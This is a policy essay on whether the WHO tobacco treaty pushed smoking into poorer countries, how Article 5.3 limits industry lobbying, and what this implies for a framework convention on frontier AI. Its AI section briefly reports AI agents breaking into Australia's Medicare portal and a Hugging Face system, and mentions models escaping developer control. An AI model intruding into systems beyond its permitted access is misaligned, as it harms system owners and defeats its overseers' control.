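In 2010 China smoked 2.4 trillion cigarettes, slightly more than the next 19 countries combined. Its population is also large enough to determine the average for poorer countries on its own. The 11 low- and middle-income countries among the 20 largest markets had 2.79 billion adults, 1.11 billion of them in China.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* reports that leaving out China doesn't change the global result. The main article gives no equivalent figure for low- and middle-income countries, where leaving out China would matter most. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of China's contribution. Its consumption grew by about 0.75 trillion cigarettes in the decade to 2013. That is about 270 cigarettes per adult across those 11 countries, or more than half of the 500 by which poorer countries exceeded the forecast. The true contribution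 would be larger if the model had forecast a fall in Chinese smoking.

The time series results for single countries support the same conclusion. Among the eight largest markets in the poorer group, only China and India had a statistically clear upward shift in consumption after 2003, and India's consumption then began to fall faster than before. Indonesia, the Philippines, Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Ukraine had no clear upward shift. Estimates for one country are imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate rise. But Philip Morris and its rivals compete freely in most of these six markets, so a large relocation should have been most visible there.

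The rise in China can hardly be due to relocation by those companies, because the state monopoly supplies nearly the whole market. The rise also started too early for the treaty to have caused it. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the monopoly's monthly sales from 2000 to 2017. Consumption per person rose by 23.5% between 2000 and 2005, before China began to implement the treaty, and by another 20.3% between 2006 and 2013.

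Consumption began to fall only when China's government adopted its own measures. In late 2013 it banned the use of public money to buy cigarettes and told officials not to smoke in public places. In 2015 it raised the tobacco tax and, unlike in 2009, let the increase pass through to retail prices, which rose by about 10%. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 2015 tax increase reduced average consumption by 10% over the following two years, compared with 0.25% for the treaty in the period when it was the only new policy.

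### A leakage rate from real data

Hoffman's forecasts can be used to calculate a leakage rate, which is the rise in smoking elsewhere divided by the fall where the rules are strict. The treaty covers both rich and poorer countries, so the calculation assumes that rich countries applied it more strictly and that this drove companies, and smoking, into poorer ones.

The adult populations of the 20 largest markets can serve as a proxy for those of the two groups. The nine rich countries had about 0.70 billion adults, so 1,000 fewer cigarettes each comes to 0.70 trillion fewer a year. The 11 poorer countries had 2.79 billion adults, so 500 more each comes to 1.39 trillion more. Leakage would then be 1.39/0.70, or about 200%. Because the poorer countries had four times as many adults, an increase of only 250 cigarettes each would have cancelled the whole reduction in the rich ones.

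The answer depends heavily on which estimates go into the calculation.

| Estimates used, for 2013 | Fall in rich countries | Rise in poorer countries | Implied leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.70 trillion | 1.39 trillion | About 200% |
| Forecast, minus China's growth | 0.70 trillion | 0.64 trillion | About 90% |
| Time series | 0.15 trillion | 1.09 trillion | Over 700% |
| Time series, minus China | 0.15 trillion | 0.31 trillion | About 210% |

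The second row assumes that China would otherwise have stayed at its 2003 level. The time series rows add up each group's estimated yearly shifts over ten years, including estimates that could easily be zero. The resulting percentage means very little because its denominator, 0.15 trillion, is so small and uncertain.

Taken literally, a rate of 200% would mean that the treaty had increased smoking by about 200 cigarettes a year for the average adult across all 20 countries. But in the study's own forecast for the world, a difference of 150 cigarettes in 2008 was statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the study can't establish that the treaty did net harm. The 200% figure also counts China's increase as leakage, although most of that increase had another cause. Removing China more than halves the rate by either method. The remaining leakage would still be serious if companies were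 responsible for all of it, and the main reason to think they were not is that people in these countries were getting richer.

### Rising incomes or relocated marketing

Xu and colleagues found that faster economic growth went with higher cigarette consumption in China. Incomes there grew faster than cigarette prices, so a pack took a smaller share of a worker's pay each year. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* itself names rising incomes as a possible cause of the increase in Asia and other poorer regions.

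The study's forecast takes each country's economy into account, but its equation relies on how income affected smoking before 2003. If the economic growth that followed was faster than anything in the earlier data, or made a daily pack affordable for hundreds of millions more people, the forecast would be too low. The gap between forecast and actual smoking would then look the same as an increase caused by tobacco companies.

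There is some evidence that income wasn't the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which changes in affordability could not fully explain why consumption fell in rich countries but was higher in poorer ones. They also cite a count that found 81 times as many tobacco advertisements in a group of low-income countries as in high-income ones. Because the count covers only one point in time, it doesn't show whether companies had moved advertising from elsewhere. Linking such a shift to the treaty would require similar counts from before and after 2003.

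Hoffman's preferred explanation is that strict rules in rich countries and growing purchasing power in poor ones both made poor countries more attractive to tobacco companies, which shifted their marketing and lobbying there. The study had no data on where companies spent their money. In York University's press release, Hoffman said that the treaty "could even have unintentionally caused harm" in this way, but prefaced this with "If this is true". Global Strategy Lab's 2025 article is less cautious. It says that stricter rules gave companies an incentive to shift their efforts, and places this directly after the consumption figures as though it explained them.

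In a published reply to the study, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) accepted its overall conclusions but put more weight on conditions in poorer countries. They argued that rules from rich countries often fail elsewhere. In India, for example, many people buy cigarettes one at a time and may never see the warning on the pack. The three authors wanted more help with quitting and more use of less harmful nicotine products. Yach had helped to develop the treaty as a senior WHO official. By 2019, however, all three worked for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which received US$80 million a year from Philip Morris International, a company that sells these alternative nicotine products. Their point about single cigarettes is sound regardless of their funding, but their proposed remedy would also benefit the foundation's donor.

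Much of the industry's expansion into Asia and eastern Europe also happened too early for either study to detect. Both studies test for a change after the treaty's adoption or ratification, so they treat the effects of any earlier expansion as part of the existing trend. They can test whether the treaty eased or worsened relocation, but not how much smoking rich countries' earlier laws had already shifted abroad.

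On current evidence, cigarette consumption shifted towards poorer countries after 2003, but China accounts for much of the shift, and rising incomes explain the change there better than foreign companies do. Elsewhere the increase is smaller and less certain, though relocation may have contributed to it, and youth smoking mostly fell. Showing that the treaty pushed smoking into the developing world would require evidence about tobacco companies as well as their customers.

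### The company figures that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be each large company's cigarette sales, prices, marketing budget and lobbying costs, by country and year, from the mid-1990s onwards. Researchers could then see what happened after a particular law. For example, when Britain banned most tobacco advertising in 2003, British companies may have moved the money they had spent on it to Nigeria or Vietnam. Local manufacturers that had never advertised in Britain would serve as a comparison. If both groups increased their spending in those countries equally, rising demand would be the likelier cause. If only the British companies did, and more people then took up smoking, that would be good evidence of relocation.

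Sales figures would have to separate new consumption from sales taken from rivals. Marketing figures would need to include sponsorship, payments to shopkeepers and online promotion, or a company could appear to cut its spending when it had only changed how it advertised. Internal planning documents would also help, because they can show whether managers moved a budget because of a law or had planned to move it anyway.

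Some of this information exists but is not public. GHDx, a catalogue of health data, lists a commercial database from the market research firm Euromonitor that covers prices, taxes, and legal and illicit sales for most countries since 1999. The entry doesn't mention marketing or lobbying budgets. Hoffman and colleagues used commercial sources like this one when official figures were missing, and found that the sellers were often vague about where their numbers came from.

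They want the treaty to require every Party to publish yearly figures on tobacco production, trade and sales, and point to New Zealand, which has had reporting laws since 1990. Those figures would improve estimates of smoking but would not show what companies spend. Under Article 13, a Party without a comprehensive advertising ban must make tobacco companies disclose what they spend on any advertising that remains legal, but the government that receives the figures can decide not to publish them.

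## Whether the industry can be kept out of tobacco policy

Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, and its guidelines recommend that they make tobacco companies report what they spend on marketing and lobbying. Few governments follow the guidelines closely. This affects relocation because a company that fails to stop a law in one country can try harder in the next, where officials may know little about the company.

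### One binding sentence and 34 pieces of advice

Under Article 5.3, a single sentence, Parties making or carrying out tobacco control policy "shall act to protect" it from the industry's commercial and other interests, in line with their national law. This is a legal duty, but the article doesn't specify what a government must do. The reference to national law also gives some flexibility to a country whose constitution protects lobbying.

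The COP unanimously adopted detailed guidelines on this in 2008. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) describes them as eight recommendations divided into 34 more specific measures. The guidelines start from the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health. A cigarette company earns more when more people smoke, which is what a health ministry is trying to prevent. Most industries are different. A car maker can profit from safer cars, so a transport ministry can reasonably ask it to help write a safety standard. If the premise is right, a cigarette maker that helps write a smoking law has good reason to want the law to fail.

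Officials should therefore meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and should put the meeting on the public record. A tax office may have to explain to a manufacturer how a new tax stamp works, but it doesn't need the manufacturer's views on how high the tax should be. Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, including offers to draft laws. They should have conflict-of-interest rules for officials on matters such as gifts and jobs in the industry after leaving office. Tobacco companies should get no tax breaks or other special benefits, and state-owned companies should follow the same rules as private ones. The remaining recommendations are to teach officials about the industry's tactics, require accurate information from companies and limit the publicity they gain from charity.

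All of this is advice unless a country makes it law. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) lists nine countries that have written Article 5.3 into their tobacco legislation, most recently Peru in November 2024. Others rely on circulars or codes of conduct. Campaigners sometimes confuse advice with legal duty. Assunta, for instance, calls a regular awareness programme for officials a legal obligation, although it comes from the guidelines.

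The binding sentence requires each Party to protect its own policies, but it doesn't clearly stop a Party from promoting its tobacco company abroad, a gap that bears directly on relocation. Assunta lists seven countries where Japanese embassies supported the business of Japan Tobacco's international arm. In Cambodia, the embassy helped arrange a conservation agreement between the company and the environment ministry. Japan and Cambodia are both Parties, and Japan's government owns part of Japan Tobacco.

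### Ethiopia's strict law and its duty to consult

Ethiopia ratified the treaty in 2014. In 2016 Japan Tobacco's international arm paid US$510 million for 40% of the state tobacco monopoly, and the next year paid US$434 million for another 30%. The company described Ethiopia as an important addition to its business in emerging markets and expected sales to keep rising. In 2019 the Ethiopian parliament unanimously passed one of the most comprehensive tobacco laws in Africa, which aimed in part to limit the industry's influence.

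Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues (2022), in *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*, compared that law with the eight recommendations.

| Recommendation in the 2008 guidelines | Ethiopia's 2019 law |
|---|---|
| Raise awareness of tobacco's harms and the industry's interference | Omitted |
| Limit contact with the industry and make it transparent | Largely included |
| Refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements | Omitted |
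| Avoid conflicts of interest for officials | Largely included |
| Require transparent and accurate information from the industry | Omitted |
| Regulate "socially responsible" activities | Partly included, through a ban on charitable contributions |
| Give no preferential treatment | Omitted |
| Treat state-owned companies like any other | Omitted |

The researchers also interviewed 21 people in the months after the law passed: ten from health bodies, seven from elsewhere in government and four campaigners or staff of non-governmental organisations. Officials at the food and drug agency, which is responsible for tobacco control, knew Article 5.3 well, but officials in other departments had barely heard of it, and some thought it would be useful to discuss policy with the company.

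Even officials who wanted to keep the company out felt they had to invite it. A 2004 cabinet directive tells ministers to consult widely on draft laws, so that the cabinet hears "all opinions" before it decides. Officials at the agency understood this to include the tobacco industry and feared the cabinet would delay any draft prepared without it. Hirpa and colleagues point out that the directive calls for consultation with organised groups only "if found necessary". Ethiopia could therefore have followed both the directive and the guidelines, but no one had told officials how to reconcile them.

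Ethiopia's customs service signed an agreement with the company to share information and training on smuggling. Customs officials saw a common interest, since smuggled cigarettes reduced both the company's sales and the government's tax revenue. According to one interviewee, the company had argued that the government had to protect it from illicit products if it was going to invest in the country. Cabinet ministers told health officials who objected that the government had already made its commitments. The company's large investment had gained it allies in government before the health agency had any legal means of limiting officials' contact with the company.

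The company didn't stop the law, though, which counts against the idea that any contact with the industry will defeat tobacco policy. Twenty-one interviews in 2019 also can't show what officials do now. In 2024 regional authorities closed a community hall that the company had sponsored, citing the ban on charitable contributions.

The larger study by Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, based on more than a hundred interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, found a similar divide between health officials and other officials. Those in trade or revenue usually accepted that cigarettes were bad for health, but didn't think this meant they should avoid tobacco companies. One Ugandan trade official agreed that there was a conflict of interest, "but you have to support the economy".

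### How campaigners score 100 countries

The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index tries to compare many governments, whereas interviews give a close view of one at a time. The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, a campaigning research group in Bangkok, produces the index with support from Bloomberg's foundation and the Gates Foundation. The index covered 33 countries in its first edition, in 2019, and 100 in its 2025 edition.

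Civil society groups score their own countries on 20 questions drawn from the guidelines, using only public information. The questions cover, for example, whether the government accepts laws drafted with the industry, whether senior officials attend its events, and whether retired ministers work for it. *2025 U.S. Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Gray-Lkhagvadorj, 2025) explains that a score of 5 means the most interference, 1 means little or none, and 0 means that the scorers found no evidence or that the question doesn't apply. When they find several incidents, they use an average. The scores add up to a total out of 100, where higher is worse. For most countries, the 2025 edition covers April 2023 to March 2025.

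| Area (number of questions) | Worst possible | Brunei | United Kingdom | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in making policy (4) | 20 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| Corporate charity (1) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Benefits to the industry (2) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Unnecessary contact (3) | 15 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Lack of transparency (2) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Conflicts of interest (3) | 15 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
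| Lack of preventive measures (5) | 25 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 45 | 61 | 89 |

The published American score is 94, although the marks add up to 89. One question concerns delegations to the COP and doesn't apply to a country outside the treaty, so the index divides 89 by 95 instead of 100. The adjustment also increases the rise since 2023, when the score was 80. Gray-Lkhagvadorj uses 89 and reports a rise of nine points, while the global report uses 94 and reports a rise of 14. The United States ranks near the bottom on either figure. The government withdrew its proposed ban on menthol cigarettes, and the number of registered tobacco lobbyists and lobbying firms in the states rose by 24% in a year.

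Britain scored 45 on the 2025 Tobacco Industry Interference Index, placing it joint 17th. Its health department has told every part of government to publish its correspondence with tobacco companies and the minutes of any meetings. It loses points because tobacco companies may still make political donations and because its register of lobbyists is voluntary outside Scotland. Its score was three points better than in 2023, which Tobacco Tactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) describes as a real improvement.

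Brunei's first-place ranking shows the main weakness of the method. Brunei received a 0 on 12 of the 20 questions. It is an absolute monarchy without an elected parliament, so companies have fewer politicians to lobby and outsiders have fewer records to search. Where scorers found nothing, the government may keep its distance from the industry, or it may just publish little. Brunei received the worst possible mark on the question about registering lobbyists. American lobbyists, by contrast, have to disclose their clients and spending, and Gray-Lkhagvadorj acknowledges that this openness produces more evidence to count against the United States.

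Uruguay's score is hard to interpret for a related reason. It worsened more than any other country's in the 2023 edition and improved more than any other country's in the 2025 edition. The improvement partly reflects a real change, since a court had suspended a decree that weakened plain packaging. But the 2025 report also gives Uruguay credit because researchers didn't see some of the interference they had recorded before, which could mean that the industry backed off or that it became more discreet.

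Small changes in a country's score mean even less. The report's headline finding is that interference worsened in 46 of the 90 countries with an earlier score and improved in 34, but more than half of the 90 moved by three points or fewer. A different volunteer judging the same newspaper article more harshly might produce a change that small. Because local groups do the scoring, a 50 in Thailand may not represent the same amount of interference as a 50 in Ukraine. The index is most useful as a list of documented incidents with a rough ranking.

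### New Zealand's fall from 2nd to 53rd

New Zealand's fall of 51 places is too large to be a scoring accident. Its total score rose from 27 in 2023 to 61 in 2025, after an election replaced a government that was trying to end smoking almost completely. The previous parliament had passed a law to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the supply of tobacco and ban sales to anyone born after 2008. The new coalition repealed these measures in early 2024, before they took effect.

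The repeal and the tax cut on heated tobacco both contributed to the worse score. Officials at the health ministry and the Treasury had advised against the tax cut, warning that the main beneficiary would probably be Philip Morris, the only company supplying heated tobacco in the country. The index also counts links between the government and the company. One minister had been Philip Morris's corporate affairs manager from 2011 to 2014, and one of the company's lobbyists attended the new ministers' swearing-in. *Aotearoa plummets from 2nd to 53rd in Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Shields, Ball and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same list of causes.

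It is harder to establish whether the industry brought about the repeal. Hoek, Waa and colleagues compared the politicians' statements with the industry's in *Looking back and planning ahead* (2025) and found that coalition members used familiar tobacco company arguments about prohibition and illicit trade. But a politician can believe that bans create black markets without having heard it from a tobacco company. New Zealand doesn't require lobbyists to disclose what they do, so researchers can't trace who persuaded whom.

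A study published in August 2026 makes New Zealand's earlier second place look odd. Melissa-Jade Gregan of the University of Auckland and her colleagues interviewed 21 politicians, officials, political journalists and health experts between March 2021 and May 2023, when the country's reputation was at its height. Gregan told the Science Media Centre, in *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying*, that New Zealand had put only one of the guidelines' 34 measures largely into practice. That measure was a register of meetings with the industry, and only the health ministry and customs kept one.

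So the country came second in the world with almost no formal protection. Some politicians told the researchers that companies left them alone because their minds were already made up. Others worried about how a meeting would look in the newspapers. One readily admitted that he didn't know about Article 5.3. These attitudes kept the industry at a distance, but nothing obliged the next government to keep its distance too.

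The industry was also active while the country still ranked well. National Committee Against Smoking's *New Zealand* (2026), a French campaign group's summary of the study, reports that Philip Morris approached public hospitals in 2018 and 2019 to offer heated tobacco for trials with patients who wanted to quit. One hospital director replied that the hospital had no policy on dealing with tobacco companies. Health officials reminded hospitals of Article 5.3 only after the press reported the approaches. The company also met advisers attached to the Treasury and the tax authority to ask for favourable tax treatment of the same products.

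Gregan and her colleagues want New Zealand to write Article 5.3 into law and apply it to members of parliament. Such a law would have put the contacts behind the 2024 tax cut on the record. It would not have prevented the repeal, since a parliamentary majority that wants to repeal one tobacco law can usually repeal another.

### Ministers and members of parliament

Rules for civil servants do little when someone else makes the decision. Canada adopted guidance in December 2024 that covers about 350,000 federal officials but exempts members of parliament, senators and their staff. The Dutch code of conduct doesn't apply to parliament either, even though the Netherlands ranks joint fourth in the index.

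Industry lobbyists have influenced tobacco laws in Slovenia and Malaysia. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain packaging from 2020 to 2023, and the delay went through. Documents released by the country's anti-corruption commission show that lobbyists wrote the justification for the amendment and the members copied it into their bill. In Malaysia, the health ministry wanted to ban selling tobacco to anyone born from 2007 onwards. Parliament passed the law in 2023 without this ban, and the deputy health minister admitted to members that the tobacco and vaping industries had lobbied successfully against it.

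The cases of Slovenia and Malaysia are better evidence than any ranking, because each has a specific rule, a known change to it and a record of who asked for the change. Lobbying can also fail, as it did in Ghana, where parliament passed a tobacco tax rise in May 2023 although industry allies had approached individual legislators to block it.

### The disagreements at COP11

The industry might also exert influence at the treaty's own meetings. At COP11, the Parties' decisions on stricter optional measures and on funding left governments largely free to choose how much to do. The Parties postponed the argument over who should fill the funding gap and set no common minimum standard for e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches.

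Campaigners tend to blame the industry for slow progress. Assunta and Dela Rosa (2025) write in the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* that Parties named industry interference as their main challenge in that year's reports. The reports are less clear. More Parties listed a shortage of staff or money than interference, but half of those that reported interference ranked it first.

Shrinking aid budgets can explain the weak funding decision without any lobbying by the tobacco industry. Governments with less aid money have their own reasons to avoid a fixed commitment, and they do the same in treaties where no tobacco company has an interest.

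States disagree about newer products. At least 46 countries have banned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, while New Zealand has halved its tax on heated tobacco. Sweden's trade minister has defended snus to the EU as "our way of life". Delegates from these countries would have argued in Geneva even if no company had spoken to them. But companies helped shape some of the national positions. Assunta attributes Sweden's light rules on nicotine pouches partly to industry influence, and a Swedish diplomat who defends those rules may be sincerely representing a policy for which manufacturers lobbied years earlier.

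Direct participation by the industry seems uncommon. The index rates governments on whether they allow industry representatives into their COP delegations or accept sponsorship for their delegates. Of the 95 Parties it covers, 80 received a 1, the mark for little or no interference. China, Guatemala, Madagascar and the Philippines received a 5. China's mark is unsurprising, given its state monopoly. The marks cover the period before COP11, including the previous session in 2024, but they still suggest that companies work mainly through governments at home. Even so, a few determined delegations can hold up a text, because the COP tries to decide by consensus.

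### Who loses when the industry is excluded

Some politicians and officials think the guidelines are undemocratic as well as inconvenient. One of the New Zealand interviewees said it would be unhealthy in a democracy to refuse to sit down with people. Ethiopian revenue officials saw consultation as part of transparent government, because a company that has to obey a law should be able to say whether it can comply. Foreign donors such as the World Bank have encouraged poorer countries to consult businesses on new rules, so a health ministry that refuses may appear to be breaking good practice.

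Advocates of less harmful nicotine products argue that if officials discount evidence because a tobacco company paid for it, they may reject a product that would have saved lives. Manufacturers know a great deal about what their products contain and who buys them, and some of this may be relevant to smokers who can't quit. In Panama, a harm reduction association backed a court case against the national ban on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, arguing that the ban denied 200,000 adult smokers a less harmful alternative. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, but on the ground that too few legislators had voted for it.

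The guidelines partly answer this complaint. They allow contact that regulation requires, and a regulator can order a company to submit its test results without asking for its advice on the law. University laboratories can check those results using products bought in a shop, but such checks are harder to arrange for a frontier AI model. A company can also respond to a public consultation in writing, where everyone can read its response, but it loses private meetings and the chance to write the first draft of the law.

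Finance and trade ministries also keep their role in tobacco policy. The guidelines apply to the whole government because tax and trade decisions affect smoking, and their officials may still need to speak to manufacturers about excise payments or customs fraud. In Ethiopia and Uganda, health officials had adopted rules that other ministries had no part in making and saw little reason to follow. A list of permitted contacts, agreed with each ministry, would help more than another instruction to avoid the industry. Of the three countries in the study by Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, only India has formal guidance on which meetings are necessary.

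The reply is weaker for people who aren't tobacco companies but agree with them. The index's questions cover any person or body "working to further" the industry's interests. The wording is broad because front groups exist. In *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states, some participants described industry representatives approaching officials while posing as non-governmental organisations. But the wording could also catch a vapers' association that takes no industry money, or a doctor who thinks smokers should switch. Compulsory disclosure of funding would separate most front groups from independent critics, and officials could then hear the critics.

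The index doesn't separate industry influence from the merits of a policy well. Its report treats a ban on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco as a sign that a government has resisted the industry's account of harm reduction. But a government might allow e-cigarettes because a company lobbied for them or because the government's own scientists thought they would reduce smoking. Telling which requires evidence about both the lobbying and the product. The premise of an irreconcilable conflict between the industry and public health is convincing for cigarettes. When a company also sells possible replacements for cigarettes, that premise is a good reason to distrust its motives, but it doesn't settle whether the replacements are safer.

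### Whether Article 5.3 leads to stronger laws or less smoking

Supporters of Article 5.3 of the treaty think it can keep the industry out of tobacco policy. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* calls the article "an essential foundation" for progress and cites Britain as an example, with some of the most advanced tobacco policies in the world and one of the highest levels of compliance with the article. Britain also has experienced civil servants, well-funded campaigners and high tobacco taxes, so we can't tell from Britain alone how much the article contributed.

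In *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) support the article but say there is limited evidence that national measures under it are effective. The evidence is limited partly because governments have tried so little of it. An extensive review they cite found that countries had implemented only 16% of the guidelines' recommendations.

The index can't fill the gap, because a country's interference score partly reflects its tobacco laws. When New Zealand repealed its law, for example, the repeal itself added to the country's score. A finding that countries with high scores have weaker laws would therefore be partly circular.

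The WHO ratings of tobacco laws, which are separate from the index, allow a rough check. Four countries have all six MPOWER measures at the best-practice level. In the Global Tobacco Index (2025) rankings, the Netherlands is joint fourth, Mauritius joint 14th, Brazil joint 59th and Türkiye joint 85th. A country can evidently have strong tobacco laws without ranking well on interference. Strong laws may even attract more interference, since companies have less reason to lobby a government that already does what they want.

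There is some evidence for the first step, that the rules change how companies behave. In two of the 17 Indian states, participants said that after the state adopted an Article 5.3 policy, the industry reduced or stopped its open approaches to senior health officials and turned to junior officials instead. In another state, participants said that company representatives bypassed senior officials and went to elected politicians. In each case, the companies relocated their lobbying within a single government. Those that turned to junior officials were probably worse off, because junior officials can't rewrite a law as politicians can.

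None of these findings extends to smoking itself. New Zealand's smoking rate stopped falling between 2023 and 2025, as Richard Edwards of the University of Otago told the Science Media Centre, but the repeal doesn't explain this because the repealed measures had never been in force. A better test would compare countries that wrote Article 5.3 into law, such as Peru and Uganda, with similar countries that had no such rule, measuring how long later tobacco bills took and how much legislators weakened them. Researchers would still need to allow for the fact that parliaments willing to restrict tobacco lobbyists would probably be willing to pass tobacco controls anyway.

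## The case for a framework convention on frontier AI

A ban on smoking in restaurants protects diners even if tobacco companies move their business abroad. A national law on frontier AI gives less protection if developers relocate, because a model trained in one country can do harm in any other. A company might carry out its largest training runs (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) in a country that doesn't regulate them, or rent computing power there. It might also move its legal seat, or its researchers might leave for foreign employers. Even if nobody moves, a strict law might shift development to places with weaker rules by holding back domestic developers while foreign competitors take their customers.

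### A stronger reason for a treaty than tobacco had

The need for an international agreement is easier to explain for AI than it was for tobacco, where the treaty's advocates struggled to say why domestic measures such as taxes required one. In June 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) run by the American company OpenAI broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes this and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulating every developer in Australia would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion.

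Relocation can undermine a national law on frontier AI more than one on tobacco. Suppose country A hosts ten equally dangerous AI projects a year and passes a law that stops six of them, but three of the six start up again in country B. Leakage, the share of stopped projects that restart abroad, is 3/6, or 50%. If the harm came from cigarettes, A's residents would still get the full benefit of their law, since smoking in B doesn't damage their lungs. But if the harm is a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, the three projects in B threaten A's residents too, and they get only half the protection they expected. A's government may hesitate to pass the law unless B does the same.

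The case for a treaty is strongest for the most capable models and for harms that cross borders. A government can address some other harms without a treaty. It can stop employers from using a biased hiring program, no matter who wrote it or where, much as it can ban smoking in bars.

The argument has some support in China as well as in the West. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that individual countries struggle to constrain AI through their own rules and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The paper also criticises export controls on technology, one of the few ways other countries could put pressure on a state that refused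 to join.

A government that doesn't want to wait for a treaty can regulate sales instead. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU no matter where they were trained, so a company gains little by leaving the EU if it still wants customers there. But a rule on sales doesn't reach a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally and outside the EU, and it does little about a stolen model. For those cases, the rules have to apply where the developer works.

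### Villalobos and Maas's hybrid

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most detailed argument for this kind of treaty. They argue that most proposals for international AI bodies borrow an existing institution by loose analogy and neglect how the treaty itself would work. They compare a framework convention with what they call the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a separate, detailed treaty for each problem.

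Proponents of a framework convention fear that a piecemeal approach would produce rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on rules for model safety that were mild enough to preserve their lead. Developing countries that felt excluded might then join a second treaty, perhaps led by China, with strict safety measures and strong duties to share the benefits of AI. Developers could then choose between the two treaties. A framework convention might bring both groups into one system by starting with general duties that each can accept and leaving the harder questions to protocols.

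The second argument is that a framework convention lets governments write the details later, when they know more. They don't yet know what future models will be able to do or which safeguards will work. Multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a detailed treaty drafted in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. Some governments will treat the minimum as all they need to do, and others will join the main treaty for the credit but stay out of the protocols. A weak convention can also displace better ideas by giving the impression that someone is already regulating AI. They cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so talks on the protocols are also likely to be slow.

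They give the delays for three environmental treaties. The tobacco treaty, which they don't include, falls in the middle.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between the two entering into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Tobacco | Illicit trade protocol | 13 years |
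| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were already working on substitutes. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they have no safer substitute ready to sell. A ten-year wait would be far too long, and Villalobos and Maas accept that AI's risks may be more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change.

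The proposed convention is a hybrid that would cover most international questions about AI in general terms but impose detailed duties from the start wherever states already agree. A precedent is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for transport and left liability to a later protocol. For AI, the detailed duties would include "red lines", such as a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or that almost anyone could misuse. An international institution would check compliance immediately. If states refused a full system of checks, the treaty would create a basic one, which its Conference of the Parties could extend without negotiating a protocol. The treaty would also list the protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

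The tobacco treaty's record supports this design. Countries changed their laws most where the treaty's text or guidelines were specific, and its effect on smoke-free laws weakened within a few years of ratification. If governments are most willing to act just after joining, a treaty that delays its specific duties for a decade will introduce them when governments are less willing to accept them.

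Villalobos and Maas mention tobacco only in a footnote, where they cite Article 6, on tax, as a minimum that leaves ambitious governments free to do more. Article 6 is an unfortunate example, because it shows how low a minimum can be when negotiators want everyone to accept it.

The hybrid depends on states agreeing about something specific, and there is little evidence of such agreement. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on two resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, which support AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". A government can vote for those words without accepting a ban on anything. The proposed red lines have also become much harder to agree on. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on highly advanced systems that plan far ahead could take existing products off the market.

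Villalobos and Maas's most useful proposal against relocation is to attach economic consequences to non-compliance, which could include losing access to members' markets. They point to a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. A company that moved to an uncertified country would then lose customers, whereas a cigarette maker can export freely to a country outside the tobacco treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in a similar way.

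To show that economic incentives work, they cite a 2022 study led by Steven Hoffman, who also led the critical study of the tobacco treaty's effect on smoking. The 2022 study found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement was the only design feature with the potential to make such treaties more effective. This supports the hybrid over an ordinary framework convention and suggests that an AI treaty copied closely from the tobacco treaty, which has no penalties, would disappoint.

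### The tobacco treaty's tools, applied to AI

An AI treaty would need a common minimum standard that outsiders can check as easily as they can measure a cigarette warning with a ruler. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, completes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would take about 29 days to pass that threshold, so its operator would almost certainly notice.

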